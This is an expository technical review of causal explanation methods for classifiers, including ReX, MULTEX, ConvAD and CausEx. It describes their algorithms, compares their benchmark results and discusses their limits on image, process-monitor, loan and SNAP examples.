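ReX is an open-source tool that finds approximate explanations for image classifiers by hiding parts of a picture and checking whether the label stays the same. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works and compares it with eight other tools. ReX needs only the top label for each image it submits, so it can explain a commercial classifier without access to its internals.

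### How ReX works

ReX builds a separate causal model for every image. Each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel keeps its original colour and 0 if a fixed masking value replaces it. The output variable O is 1 if the network gives the partly masked image the original label, and 0 otherwise. No pixel variable affects another. An explanation is a set of pixels that meets two conditions:

- Restoring these pixels in a fully masked image gives O = 1.
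- No strict subset of them does the same.

This explanation is sufficient for only one setting of the remaining pixels. Chockler and Halpern require an explanation to guarantee the label in every context that the person asking considers possible. A cat's head might produce the label "cat" on a blank background but not with a large dog next to it, and ReX tests only the blank background.

Chockler and colleagues prove that such a set of pixels corresponds to an actual cause under the 2015 definition, provided that the blank image has a different label. But the proof shows only that masking those pixels is a cause of the network not labelling the blank image "cat". Masking them in the original photograph may not remove the label, since other parts of the cat may be enough to produce it.

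Checking whether a set is an explanation is co-NP-complete, because it requires ruling out every smaller set that might work. ReX therefore starts with large pieces. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles, which the paper calls superpixels, and runs the network on the 14 versions of the image that show one, two or three of them.

Next, ReX gives each rectangle a responsibility score. It looks for versions of the image in which the rectangle is visible and the label is unchanged, but would change if the rectangle were hidden too. If k is the smallest number of hidden rectangles in any such version, the score is 1/(k + 1). Suppose the network labels a photo "bus" whenever at least one of two wheels is visible, and the wheels are in different rectangles. Hiding one wheel changes the label only if the other is already hidden, so k = 1 and each rectangle scores 1/2. If the label requires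 both wheels, hiding either one changes it, so k = 0 and each rectangle scores 1.

The paper also defines "sufficient responsibility", which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel or rectangle. This reverses the scores for the bus, so each rectangle gets 1 if either wheel is enough and 1/2 if the label requires both. In one of the paper's examples, the label requires two rectangles together and each gets 0.5, which matches this definition but not the formula in the algorithm. Depending on which score a ReX responsibility map shows, a middling value could mean either that another region can replace this one or that this region is sufficient only in combination with another.

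ReX then divides each promising rectangle into four and repeats the procedure. If the label requires two rectangles together, ReX keeps one fully visible while it refines the other, then swaps them. It stops when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same score. The scores can be equal early on, for example when the important object is in the exact centre and each rectangle contains a quarter of it.

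An unlucky initial partition can distort the scores, so ReX repeats the process with new random partitions, 20 times by default. Each time, it divides a piece's score evenly among its pixels. It then ranks the pixels by their total scores. For a photo of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one round gives only a crude map. After 30 rounds the map has two clear peaks, and after 100 the area around the rear tyre dominates.

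In the last step, ReX adds pixels to a masked image in order of rank until the original label returns. The resulting set is always sufficient, but it may not be minimal, because ReX never removes pixels that turn out to be unnecessary.

The number of calls to the network is at most proportional to 2ˢ × n × N, where s is the number of pieces in each cut, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting partitions. For a 100 × 100 pixel image with the default settings, this product is 3.2 million, whereas an exhaustive search would have to consider 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets. ReX normally makes far fewer calls because it refines only the smallest combination of rectangles that keeps the label. In the experiments, ReX took about six seconds per image.

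This shortcut assumes that important pixels lie in important rectangles. The assumption could fail if a few decisive pixels were surrounded by irrelevant ones. Chockler and colleagues accept that this can happen, especially in images designed to fool a network, but report that they do not see it in practice.

### How ReX compares with other tools

Chockler and colleagues tested ReX on three networks (ResNet50, the vision transformer ViT and ConvNeXt) and four image sets. Three are the standard collections ImageNet, VOC2012 and ECSSD. They made the fourth, "Photobombing", by placing black patches over ImageNet pictures without changing the labels.

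Grad-CAM ranks pixels using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the network. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. RISE averages the outputs over many random masks, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. None of the eight other tools produces a minimal sufficient set, so Chockler and colleagues applied ReX's last step to each tool's pixel ranking. The table gives the mean percentage of an ImageNet image that the explanation covers for ReX and the four tools described above.

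| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 33.6 | 6.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX gave the smallest explanations in all twelve combinations of network and image set. The average size given in the paper's introduction, 3 to 5 percent of the image, holds only for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt. On ViT, the averages for the four image sets range from 14 to 22 percent.

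Size is also the measure that most favours ReX, because ReX defines an explanation as a minimal sufficient set and ranks features to find one. The comparison shows which ranking leads most directly to a small sufficient set. A tool that estimates Shapley values is designed for a different purpose, so a poor result here does not mean its estimates are wrong.

Results on the other measures are more mixed. The insertion score is high if the network's confidence in the label rises quickly as pixels are added in order of rank. ReX had the best insertion score in seven of the twelve combinations, and LIME had the best in the other five, including all four on ViT.

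Another measure is the share of the explanation that lies inside a hand-drawn outline of the object. On VOC2012 with ResNet50, this share was 64 percent for ReX and at most 32 percent for every other tool. On ECSSD, however, Grad-CAM beat ReX on ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and LIME beat it on ViT. In the Photobombing images, 96 to 97 percent of ReX's explanation lay outside the black patch, the best result on every network.

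ReX never had the best deletion score, which measures how slowly confidence falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed (lower is conventionally better). On ImageNet with ResNet50, ReX scored 0.34, and GradientSHAP, another tool based on Shapley values, scored 0.10.

Chockler and colleagues reply that the measure assumes there is only one explanation. Their example is a starfish photo with four separate regions that are each enough for the label. Confidence stays high until all four are damaged, so a ranking that correctly identifies them can get a high score, which counts as bad. This explains why some images have high scores, but not why other tools score lower on the same images. Chockler and colleagues suggest that those tools score lower because their scattered deletions break up all the regions at once. If so, a low score may reflect a noisy ranking.

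Tools that treat the network as a black box differ little in speed. ReX and LIME both took about 4 seconds to rank the pixels, and RISE took about 10. Grad-CAM ranks them almost immediately, but extracting a sufficient set from its ranking brought the total to about 4 seconds, compared with 6 for ReX.

### Several explanations for one image

In many images, as in the starfish photo, a network can recognise the object from any of several parts. It may learn to do this when trained on pictures with objects partly out of view. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents MULTEX, a tool that looks for several explanations of the same label.

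MULTEX starts with ReX's responsibility map. It places a circle at a random point, masks everything outside and runs the network. If the network does not give the original label, MULTEX enlarges the circle a few times, then moves it towards an area with higher average responsibility. Once the network gives the original label, MULTEX applies ReX's extraction step inside the circle to remove unnecessary pixels. It repeats this from different starting points, then keeps as many explanations as it can without exceeding a chosen amount of overlap.

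When explanations could not overlap, MULTEX found at least two, and most often three, for 92 percent of 3,923 ImageNet pictures on ResNet50. When each explanation also had to give at least 90 percent of the network's original confidence, the share with two or more fell to 48 percent. An earlier tool, SAG, found two or more for 30 percent at its matching setting. SAG divides the image into a fixed grid of 49 squares, and it can accept a region even if the network gives that region a different top label.

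In principle, an image can have a very large number of explanations. Each explanation is a minimal set of pixels, so none contains another, and Sperner's theorem limits their number to the number of ways of choosing half of the n pixels. This is 252 for 10 pixels and about 10²⁹ for 100. A classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green reaches this limit on an entirely green image.

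Disjoint explanations also affect what counts as an actual cause. Suppose three disjoint regions are each enough for the label, and uncovering more of the image never removes the label. Changing the label then requires masking at least one pixel in each region, so every actual cause contains a pixel from all three, and no pixel can have a responsibility above 1/3. A user who sees only one region might expect hiding it to change the label, but it would not.

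Looking for more than one explanation of a prediction can reveal a network's mistakes. ResNet50 labels a photo of a tennis player "racket". MULTEX found two regions that include part of the racket and a third that shows part of the player's shorts. The network's confidence was about 0.23 for each of the first two and 0.25 for the shorts. Someone who saw only one of the racket regions would have thought the network was working as intended.

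### Are pixels causally independent?

All these results rely on a model in which no pixel affects another. Chockler and colleagues argue that this describes images accurately, because covering part of a picture breaks that part's correlation with the other pixels but does not change them.

Chockler and Halpern are less certain. They suggest, based on an example of coupled pixels, that real images may also contain causal links. They note that no current tool accounts for such links and recommend researching this.

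The defence is convincing for a finished image file, because any link between pixels would have acted while the camera was recording the picture, and the experimenter edits the file afterwards. The links would matter for questions such as what the classifier would have predicted if one of the camera's sensors had failed. Chockler and colleagues also warn that independence may not hold for networks that first identify concepts, such as "has wings", and then use them to choose a label. The MULTEX paper adds that independence is only an approximation for tabular data and spectra.

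Even if features are independent, a masked image can still be an unfair test of the network. A picture that is 97 percent flat colour may be unlike anything in the network's training data, so its response may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs.

### The choice of masking value

Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) show in *Activation-Deactivation* that masking can produce very poor explanations. They searched a photo of an ibex, a kind of wild goat, for sufficient sets of pixels, using several masking values. Each resulting set led the network EfficientNet-V2 to output "ibex", but none contained any part of the animal. The same happened with a platypus.

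They suggest this probably happens because a classifier has to give every image a label, even a plain rectangle. For plain images, it spreads its confidence almost evenly over all the labels, so a few background pixels can change the result. The set still meets ReX's definition because it produces the label when the rest of the image is masked. But this doesn't show that the network recognised the ibex from those pixels. The same caution applies to the tennis player's shorts until someone repeats the test with other masking values.

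The masking value also affects the size of explanations. With ReX on ResNet-50 and ImageNet, the average explanation covered 2.9 percent of the image with a masking value of zero and 7.0 percent with the maximum value. This difference is larger than the earlier difference between ReX and LIME. Small explanations are therefore weak evidence of quality unless the masking value is known to be neutral. Chanchal and colleagues found no value that worked best across networks and image sets.

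They instead leave the image unchanged and switch off the parts of the network that process the hidden region. In a convolutional network, each number in a layer depends on a small window of the previous layer. Their program, ConvAD, carries the mask through the network alongside the image. At each position it calculates Φ, the share of the window that is visible, and sets the number there to zero unless Φ exceeds a threshold τ. If two squares of a three-by-three window are visible, Φ is 2/9, so ConvAD keeps the number when τ = 0 but not when τ = 0.5. They used τ = 0 in all their experiments. They prove that the altered network gives the same outputs as the original when nothing is hidden.

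To test the explanations, Chanchal and colleagues pasted each one onto 100 backgrounds and measured how often the label remained, which is the β of Chockler and Halpern's partial explanations. They used three convolutional networks and 150 pictures from each of three image sets. On plain backgrounds, ConvAD's explanations usually kept the label more often than those found by masking, and they reported an average improvement of 30 to 40 percent. ConvAD's explanations also worked better than the masking ones on networks other than the one that produced them.

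When placed on backgrounds from other photographs, however, even ConvAD's explanations kept the label only about 20 percent of the time, although each had given at least 90 percent of the original confidence when it was found. Most of them would therefore be poor explanations for someone who wants to know what ensures the label in ordinary pictures.

ConvAD's explanations are also larger, averaging 7.1 percent of the image in the ResNet-50 test above, and they differ from the explanations made with masking values in more than size. On an overlap scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical regions), explanations from different masking values scored between 0.56 and 0.78 against one another, but their highest scores against ConvAD's explanations were between 0.2 and 0.47.

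The method requires access to the network's internals, which ReX does not, and it works only for convolutional networks. Some windows contain both hidden and visible parts, so information from the hidden region can leak through. Setting internal numbers to zero is still a choice of replacement value, made inside the network instead of in the image. The proof covers only the case where nothing is hidden, so experiments are needed to show how the network behaves with half of its numbers at zero.

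### A test with known answers

Nobody knows the true responsibility of each pixel in a photograph, so image experiments must use indirect measures such as size. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) avoid this problem in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* by using networks whose correct behaviour is a short logical formula. They trained each network until it gave the right answer for every possible input, then compared the scores from several tools with the exact responsibilities.

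If each variable appears only once in the formula, two passes are enough to compute these responsibilities. Take (a ∨ b) ∧ c, where ∨ means "or" and all three variables are true. The first pass works upwards and counts how many variables must change to alter each part, which is two for a ∨ b and one for c. The second pass works downwards and counts how many other variables must change before each variable becomes decisive. The variable c needs no other changes, so its responsibility is 1. Each of a and b needs the other to change, so each has responsibility 1/2. For formulas that repeat variables, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues went through the whole truth table, which is practical only for small formulas.

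They adapted ReX to this setting and called the result B-ReX. It divides the variables into groups, masks some of the groups and refines the important ones. For each number of variables from three to ten, they generated ten random formulas and measured how far each tool's scores were from the exact ones, using a distance called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. These are the averages for formulas with ten variables:

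| Tool | Only "and" and "or" | "Not" and ⊕ also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLift | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Saliency | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.206 | 0.303 |

B-ReX was closest at every size, with or without the extra operators. The tools based on Shapley values did worst of those shown. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues attribute this to the operator ⊕, under which making a variable true can raise or lower the output, depending on the value of the other operand. Averaging over many situations then mixes opposite effects.

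Two gradient-based tools, Saliency and DeepLift, outperformed B-ReX in one test on the formula (x₁ ⊕ x₂) ∧ (x₃ ⊕ x₄). The test measured how often a tool's top-ranked variables were exactly the relevant ones, under an earlier definition of relevance. B-ReX succeeded for 64 percent of inputs, Saliency for 77 percent and DeepLift for 73 percent.

The main comparison also measures every tool against responsibility, the quantity that B-ReX is designed to estimate. This is good evidence that ReX's search strategy can approximate responsibility, but it does not show that responsibility is a better measure of importance than a Shapley value.

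Formulas are also an easier case than photographs because they have a natural masking value, while no colour serves that purpose in a photograph. B-ReX sets hidden variables to "unassigned", and the experiment uses a three-valued logic in which a formula is true or false only if the assigned variables determine its value. Filling in the other variables can therefore never reverse the result.

### Predictions about processes

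The assumption of independence fails for records of events over time. Businesses and hospitals use process monitors, models that predict the outcome of a case from the events recorded so far. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose multi-organ failure leads to cardiac arrest and death. Deleting only the cardiac arrest might change the prediction but would leave a medical history that makes no sense.

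AC4PM therefore allows each event to depend on all earlier ones. Since the equations for these dependencies are unknown, the tool trains a small network on past records to generate realistic alternative histories. It looks for an alternative history with a different prediction from the original, then finds the earliest point in it where every known history that matches it up to that point also gets a different prediction. The events up to that point that differ from the original form a candidate cause. The tool discards the candidate if a smaller set of changes is enough to change the prediction. Otherwise, it gives the candidate's events a score, which is lower when there are more changes.

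Yaacov and colleagues compared AC4PM with LIME and KernelSHAP on 22 datasets, running each tool ten times on each of ten cases. When the monitor was a neural network, AC4PM gave the shortest explanations on 18 datasets and the most consistent ones on 13, but KernelSHAP ran out of memory on 12 of those 13. AC4PM was the most consistent on only one of the ten datasets where all three tools finished. It took up to 571 seconds per explanation on long records, while LIME took at most 29.

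The explanation lengths also need careful interpretation. A set of events counted as sufficient if every record in the dataset that shared those events received the same prediction. This avoids masking, but it is a weak test when few records are alike. One dataset has 576 distinct sequences among its 577 records, so a small set of events might pass only because no other record contains all of them.

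AC4PM also leaves out part of the definition that motivated it. It always uses an empty contingency, meaning that it holds no other facts fixed, because fixing later events could produce an impossible history. Yaacov and colleagues describe a patient who dies of an allergic reaction to a blood transfusion before a dangerous potassium level can kill them. To identify the reaction as the cause, one has to hold fixed the fact that the potassium did not kill the patient, just as one holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. AC4PM respects the order of events, but in a case like this it can't distinguish the reaction that caused the death from the potassium level that could have caused it later.

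## Finding causes when input features depend on each other

AC4PM has to learn from past records how events depend on one another. If experts can write the dependencies down as equations, a program can search for every actual cause of a prediction and guarantee that its list is complete. Strobel and colleagues do this with their full loan model, which adds two equations to the three given earlier:

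- high income: I = U₁
- high expenses: E = I ⊕ U₂
- negative cashflow: N = (E ∧ ¬I) ⊕ U₃
- guarantor: G = U₄
- unsecured exposure: R = (N ∧ ¬G) ⊕ U₅

The network takes all five values as inputs, and a score of at least 0.5 means high risk.

### Why independence misleads

Suppose the network gives a high-risk rating to an applicant with a low income, high expenses, healthy cashflow, a guarantor and unsecured exposure. If we treat the inputs as independent, changing any one of them doesn't alter the rating, and the minimal causes are three pairs: income and expenses, income and exposure, and expenses and exposure.

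In the linked model, this applicant's background factors are U₂ = U₃ = U₅ = 1. If we set income to high, the equations make expenses low and cashflow negative, and leave exposure unchanged. The network rates the resulting form as low risk, so the low income is a but-for cause by itself, and the two pairs that include income are no longer minimal. Expenses and exposure still form a cause, but only if we hold cashflow at its actual value, because lower expenses would otherwise make it negative.

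Someone who assumed independence would tell the applicant that income alone made no difference, which is true only of the entry on the form.

Every cause found by treating the inputs as independent still passes AC2, the but-for test under a contingency, when the model links them. This is because we can hold every other variable at its actual value, which gives the network the same input as in the independent model. The links can also let a smaller set pass, since changing one variable can now change others. The usual mistake when assuming independence is therefore to report causes that are too large and miss the smaller ones.

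### The loan example worked through

Strobel and colleagues' main example is the applicant from the first section, who scored 0.66 with a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The background factors are U₁ = U₃ = U₅ = 1 and U₂ = U₄ = 0. The table shows what happens when we change one variable and let the others follow their equations, except where we hold one of them fixed.

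| Change | Held at its actual value | Other inputs that change | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| expenses to low | nothing | none | low risk (0.41) |
| cashflow to healthy | nothing | exposure appears | high risk |
| cashflow to healthy | no exposure | none | low risk |
| income to low | nothing | expenses fall | high risk |
| guarantor added | nothing | exposure appears | high risk |
| exposure added | nothing | none | high risk |

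High expenses are a but-for cause, so their responsibility is 1. Negative cashflow is an actual cause only with exposure as the contingency, so its responsibility is 1/2. Income is not a cause under any contingency, so the rating stays the same whether expenses fall along with income or remain high. No larger set is a minimal cause.

Better cashflow creates unsecured exposure here because the background factor, U₅ = 1, reverses the equation's normal result. Negative cashflow without a guarantor normally leads to exposure. With U₅ = 1, there is no exposure in the actual case, but there is when cashflow improves.

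Suppose instead that U₅ = 1 means the applicant has put up collateral, which rules out exposure regardless of cashflow. The equation would then be R = N ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬U₅. It gives the same values for this applicant, but there would still be no exposure if cashflow improved, so negative cashflow would be a but-for cause with responsibility 1. Neither the applicant's record nor the network provides evidence for one equation over the other.

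### How the exact search works

Each variable can be part of the candidate cause, part of the contingency, or "natural", which means that it follows its equation. Even with five variables, there are 211 combinations in which the candidate cause is non-empty. For n variables there are up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 variables.

Strobel and colleagues' algorithm, CausEx, rules out many combinations at once. It tests candidate sets in order of size and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, which ensures that the causes are minimal. Within a candidate set, every variable takes the opposite of its actual value. CausEx starts with all the other variables undecided between "natural" and "contingency", and gives each an interval that covers both possibilities. To calculate with intervals, it replaces the logical operators with arithmetic that agrees with them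 whenever the inputs are 0 or 1:

- ¬a becomes 1 − a
- a ∧ b becomes ab
- a ∨ b becomes a + b − ab
- a ⊕ b becomes a + b − 2ab

The smallest and largest values of each formula are easy to find because they occur at the ends of the input intervals. CausEx then passes the intervals through the network one layer at a time, a technique called interval bound propagation. If a neuron computes 2x − 3y and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the result lies between −3 and 2. Strobel and colleagues' networks replace negative results with zero, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 2.

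At the end, CausEx has a range that contains every score the network could return under any of the remaining contingencies. The range can be wider than necessary, because the calculation forgets that two intervals may depend on the same variable, but it never leaves out a possible score. There are three possible results:

- If the whole range is at or above 0.5, no remaining contingency can change the rating, and CausEx prunes this branch of the search.
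- If the whole range is below 0.5, every remaining contingency changes the rating, and CausEx confirms the candidate as a cause.
- If the range includes 0.5, CausEx picks an undecided variable and splits the branch in two. The variable is natural in one half and belongs to the contingency in the other.

For the main loan applicant, the range for income is 0.08 to 1.00. This spans 0.5, so CausEx splits on cashflow and then on expenses. All four resulting ranges lie above 0.5, so it rejects income. Cashflow needs only one split, on exposure. CausEx prunes the half where exposure takes its natural value and confirms the half where exposure is held fixed. Expenses need no split, because once they are low, every other variable has the same value whether it is natural or held, and the range is the single score 0.41.

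After confirming a cause, CausEx keeps searching for a smaller contingency and drops branches whose contingency is already at least as large as the smallest found so far. Strobel and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns exactly the set of actual causes, each with a smallest possible contingency. For a cause with only one variable, this contingency also gives its responsibility.

The proof does not cover speed. In the worst case, CausEx never prunes early, visits about twice as many combinations as a brute-force search, and does more computation for each. How much computation pruning avoids depends heavily on which variable CausEx splits. Choosing the one with the widest interval settled 51 percent of the undecided variables per pruned branch, while none of six other rules settled more than 17 percent.

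### Speed and the number of causes

Strobel and colleagues tested CausEx on random SCMs with "and" and "or" equations and on small networks trained on data from those SCMs. A change counted if it moved the network's output by more than 0.3. They compared CausEx with brute force, an integer programming solver, and a heuristic search from *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025). Each method had 180 seconds per run and nine runs per size. The table gives median times in seconds.

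| Variables | CausEx | Brute force | Heuristic search | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 | all timed out |
| 16 | 5.2 | 6.6 | all timed out | all timed out |
| 20 | 5.8 | 92.0 | all timed out | all timed out |
| 22 | 6.7 | all timed out | all timed out | all timed out |
| 28 | 34.5 | all timed out | all timed out | all timed out |
| 30 | 122.3 (a third timed out) | all timed out | all timed out | all timed out |

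CausEx completed every run with up to 28 variables and none with 34. Whenever brute force also finished, the two methods returned the same causes. The size of the network had little effect on running time. With ten variables, CausEx took about four seconds whether the network had 96 hidden neurons or 8,160. The number of variables in the SCM limits the method, so it suits a form with a couple of dozen yes-or-no entries but could not handle the pixels of an image.

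Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7 percent had more than one minimal cause, 13.0 percent had exactly one and 18.3 percent had none, so a tool that stops at the first cause would usually miss others. But the full list can be unusable. The runs produced 10,885 causes, of which only 52 consisted of a single variable and about 40 percent involved more than eight. Few people would learn much from being told that a score would have changed if nine facts about them had all been different.

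Limiting the search to small causes makes it faster. With a limit of eight variables per cause, CausEx solved almost every run with up to 38 variables and one of nine runs with 56 variables. The guarantee then covers only causes within the limit.

### The cost of ignoring dependence

To measure the effect of assuming independence, Strobel and colleagues ran CausEx again on the same random models with all the links between inputs removed. It found 59 percent more causes, and the causes were 20 percent larger on average, but they included only 33 percent of the true minimal causes.

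Of the causes found by assuming independent features, 20.7 percent exactly matched a cause in the linked model. Another 74.3 percent had the error described above, in that they changed the outcome but included more variables than necessary. Strobel and colleagues classed the remaining 5.0 percent as spurious.

Strobel and colleagues also studied the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. Officials re-investigate a small sample of households each year to check whether the original decisions about benefits were correct. The researchers trained a network on government data to flag households for this review, then asked why it had flagged them.

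The SCM comes from the federal eligibility rules. It has ten basic facts, such as whether the household has an elderly member, and ten derived ones. For example, "elderly or disabled member" is true if either of two basic facts is true. Many households share the same 20 values, so the flagged households in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. CausEx explained all 11 in a median of 4.6 seconds, compared with 43.2 seconds for brute force. The heuristic search finished only one of them.

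The median profile had 23 minimal causes with the links in place and 50 without them. Strobel and colleagues classify 14.9 percent of the causes found without the links as spurious, because changing those inputs no longer removed the flag once the derived facts were recalculated.

"Spurious" is too strong, because the check allows no contingency and the 2015 definition does. If every other input is held at its actual value, the change removes the flag again, so each of these sets either is an actual cause or contains one. In the loan example, CausEx correctly confirms negative cashflow as a cause, but it would fail the same check because better cashflow brings exposure with it. The 14.9 percent is better understood as the share of causes for which changing a household's circumstances and letting the rules apply would not remove the flag. This may well be the more useful number for a caseworker.

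The SNAP model also leaves out some links. It treats "assets of at most $2,750" and "assets of at most $4,250" as separate basic facts, so the search can consider a household that meets the lower limit but not the higher one, which is impossible. Some of the 23 causes might disappear or shrink if the model included this link. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as the omission of deductions and state waivers, and warn against treating the 14.9 percent as a general estimate.

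The network was correct for 62.8 percent of households in the test data, compared with 60.3 percent for always giving the more common answer. We can therefore learn very little from the causes of a flag about why officials make mistakes. The comparison of search methods is unaffected because it concerns a fixed function.

### Limits of the exact search

CausEx requires every variable in the SCM to be true or false. An analyst must therefore turn an income into "high" or "not high" before the search starts, and the result cannot show how large a rise would have been enough to change the prediction. To list every cause when variables are continuous, the analyst would first have to decide which replacement values to allow. Strobel and colleagues leave continuous variables to future work.

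The guarantee also holds only for the assumed SCM, and a later section deals with errors in it.

Even with perfect equations, the search may return a cause that no one can change directly. In the SNAP model, for example, it may return the fact "eligible", which a caseworker could change only by changing one of the facts that determine it. Analysts can avoid such results by restricting which variables may appear in a cause, while still allowing the others in contingencies.

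### Faster searches with weaker guarantees

Reyd and colleagues use beam search, which builds up sets of changes one variable at a time and keeps only the most promising sets at each step. Their method needs a simulator, or some other way to find out what happens under any given intervention, and a score for how close each set comes to preventing the outcome. It works for variables with more than two values and for models with random behaviour.

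When a set prevents the outcome, the method records it as a cause and stops extending it. The search may drop a smaller cause that looks unpromising early on, so the list can be incomplete and may include sets that are not minimal. Keeping more sets at each step reduces this risk but takes longer. The analyst must also design the score for each new problem, and Reyd and colleagues give no general way to do so. In an earlier, shorter version of their paper, Strobel and colleagues report that the search often returned only some of the causes in a model of a security breach.

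Reyd and colleagues also present a variant that uses the causal graph. It looks for causes among the variables that directly affect the outcome, then works backwards to the variables that affect those. They prove that this finds every actual cause if the search at each step is exhaustive. An exhaustive search can take a lot of computation when a variable has many direct causes, and using beam search instead removes the guarantee.

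Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, provides another shortcut. *Differentiable Causal Search* (Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi, 2026) replaces the true-or-false conditions in the definition with scores for how strongly they hold, and replaces interventions with adjustable shifts in the variables' values. A program can then improve a candidate cause in small steps. On synthetic graphs, this method approximated the true causes to within about 5 percent on average and was at least 60 times faster. It does not guarantee that a particular result is an actual cause or that no other causes exist.

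*A Model of Causal Explanation on Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (Isozaki, Yamamoto and Noda, 2025) presents CENNET, a method that does not require a causal model in advance. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, CENNET infers a causal graph from data and keeps the inputs directly linked to that neuron. It then ranks combinations of input values by how much more likely they make the neuron's current value, weighted by the neuron's influence on the output.

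Isozaki and colleagues tested CENNET on data from four models written by experts, in which the direct causes of each outcome are known. CENNET ranked those causes higher than four other tools did in seven of ten tests. In one of the other three, their average rank was 28 with CENNET and 7 with LIME.

This tests how well a tool identifies causes in the world that produced the data, which may differ from what caused the network's prediction. CENNET never changes an input to see whether the prediction changes, and it uses no contingencies, so its top-ranked combinations may not be actual causes of the prediction.

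### Averaging over contingencies

Under the 2015 definition, a single contingency that reveals the dependence is enough to make something a cause. Urbaniak and colleagues replace this yes-or-no question with an average over many contingencies, which a computer can estimate from random samples. They call the result probabilistic causal impact (PCI). For a variable X it is

PCI(X) = E[ 1{X ∈ C} × ci(Yˢ, Yⁿ, y*) ],

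where E is the average over random draws, 1{X ∈ C} is 1 if the drawn set C contains X and 0 otherwise, and y* is the actual outcome. Each sample takes four steps:

1. Draw values for the background factors.
2. Draw a set C of variables to change and a contingency T to hold at its actual values.
3. Run the model with C at its actual values and T held fixed, which gives Yˢ.
4. Run it again with the same background factors and the same T, but with alternative values for C, which gives Yⁿ.

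The first run tests whether the actual values are enough for the outcome, and the second whether the outcome would change without them. The analyst chooses three ingredients:

- Γ is the probability distribution from which the program draws C and T.
- Δ is the distribution of alternative values.
- ci is the function that scores each pair of runs. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can be 1 if Yˢ matches the actual outcome and Yⁿ does not, and 0 otherwise. For a number, it can be |Yⁿ − y*| − |Yˢ − y*|.

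For the main loan applicant, suppose that the background factors are known and that Γ changes one of the five variables, each equally likely, while holding each of the other four fixed with probability 1/2. Changing expenses always changes the rating. Changing cashflow changes it only if exposure is held fixed, which happens half of the time. Changing any of the other three variables has no effect. Since each variable is changed one time in five, the PCI scores are 0.2 for expenses, 0.1 for cashflow and 0 for the rest.

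Contingencies can change the ranking of the scores as well as their size. In a version of Alice's bank with random exceptions to the rules, her gender scores 0.263 and her credit 0.199 with contingencies, but 0.210 and 0.240 without them.

Δ can limit the influence of unrealistic alternatives on the score, such as an income that nobody earns, by making them very unlikely. Urbaniak and colleagues suggest using the model's own distribution but leaving out values close to the actual one. The analyst must then decide how large a difference matters. For example, if a variable follows a bell curve and its actual value is the average, leaving out everything within half a standard deviation removes 38 percent of the distribution.

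Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, with suitable choices of Γ and Δ, a candidate has a positive score exactly when it is an actual cause. The basic idea is that if every contingency has some chance of being drawn, one that reveals the dependence adds to the average. Other contingencies cannot cancel it out when no score is negative.

The choice of Γ matters because the formula has no equivalent of AC3, the rule that a cause must have no unnecessary parts. If Γ draws several variables together, an irrelevant variable gets some credit whenever it appears alongside a real cause. If Γ draws only one at a time, the lightning and the match both score zero, even though either alone would have burned the forest. Urbaniak and colleagues recommend checking whether the ranking stays the same as the maximum size of the drawn sets increases.

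PCI also requires more information than CausEx, because the model must include probabilities for the background factors. As defined, PCI draws those factors from their general distribution without accounting for the actual outcome. It therefore leaves out part of abduction, the step that infers the background factors of the particular case, unless the analyst supplies a distribution that already reflects the outcome.

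### How far sampling reaches

In Urbaniak and colleagues' tests, listing every candidate and contingency exceeded a one-hour limit at about 17 variables. The sampling method reached between 73 and 145 variables, depending on its settings. They say in one place that it identified the right causes more than 85 percent of the time up to about 60 variables, and in another that it did so up to 89. They did not compare it with CausEx, which completed runs with 28 variables in three minutes, though on different problems and hardware.

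The test problems also suited sampling. They were enlarged versions of the story of Suzy and Billy, in which adding variables to a successful contingency never spoils it, so the program could focus on small contingencies without missing much. Other models may lack this property, because a larger contingency can block the path through which the cause acts. The property does hold for cashflow in the main loan example, where holding exposure fixed works whatever else is held fixed.

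Sampling also works with continuous outcomes. In a simulated epidemic, Urbaniak and colleagues asked whether a lockdown or mask-wearing was responsible for infections peaking above a threshold. The but-for test could not distinguish between the two policies, but PCI assigned lockdown about twice the responsibility of masks.

Urbaniak and colleagues also applied PCI to a model that a company uses to estimate property values, parts of which were trained on millions of data points. PCI spread responsibility across variables at many stages of the model, including early ones that act through others. SHAP, a widely used tool based on Shapley values, assigned almost all of it to a few variables close to the final estimate. Nobody knows the correct division of responsibility for this model, and a confidentiality agreement prevents the researchers from naming the variables. They accept that the result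 shows only that PCI can run on a system of this size.

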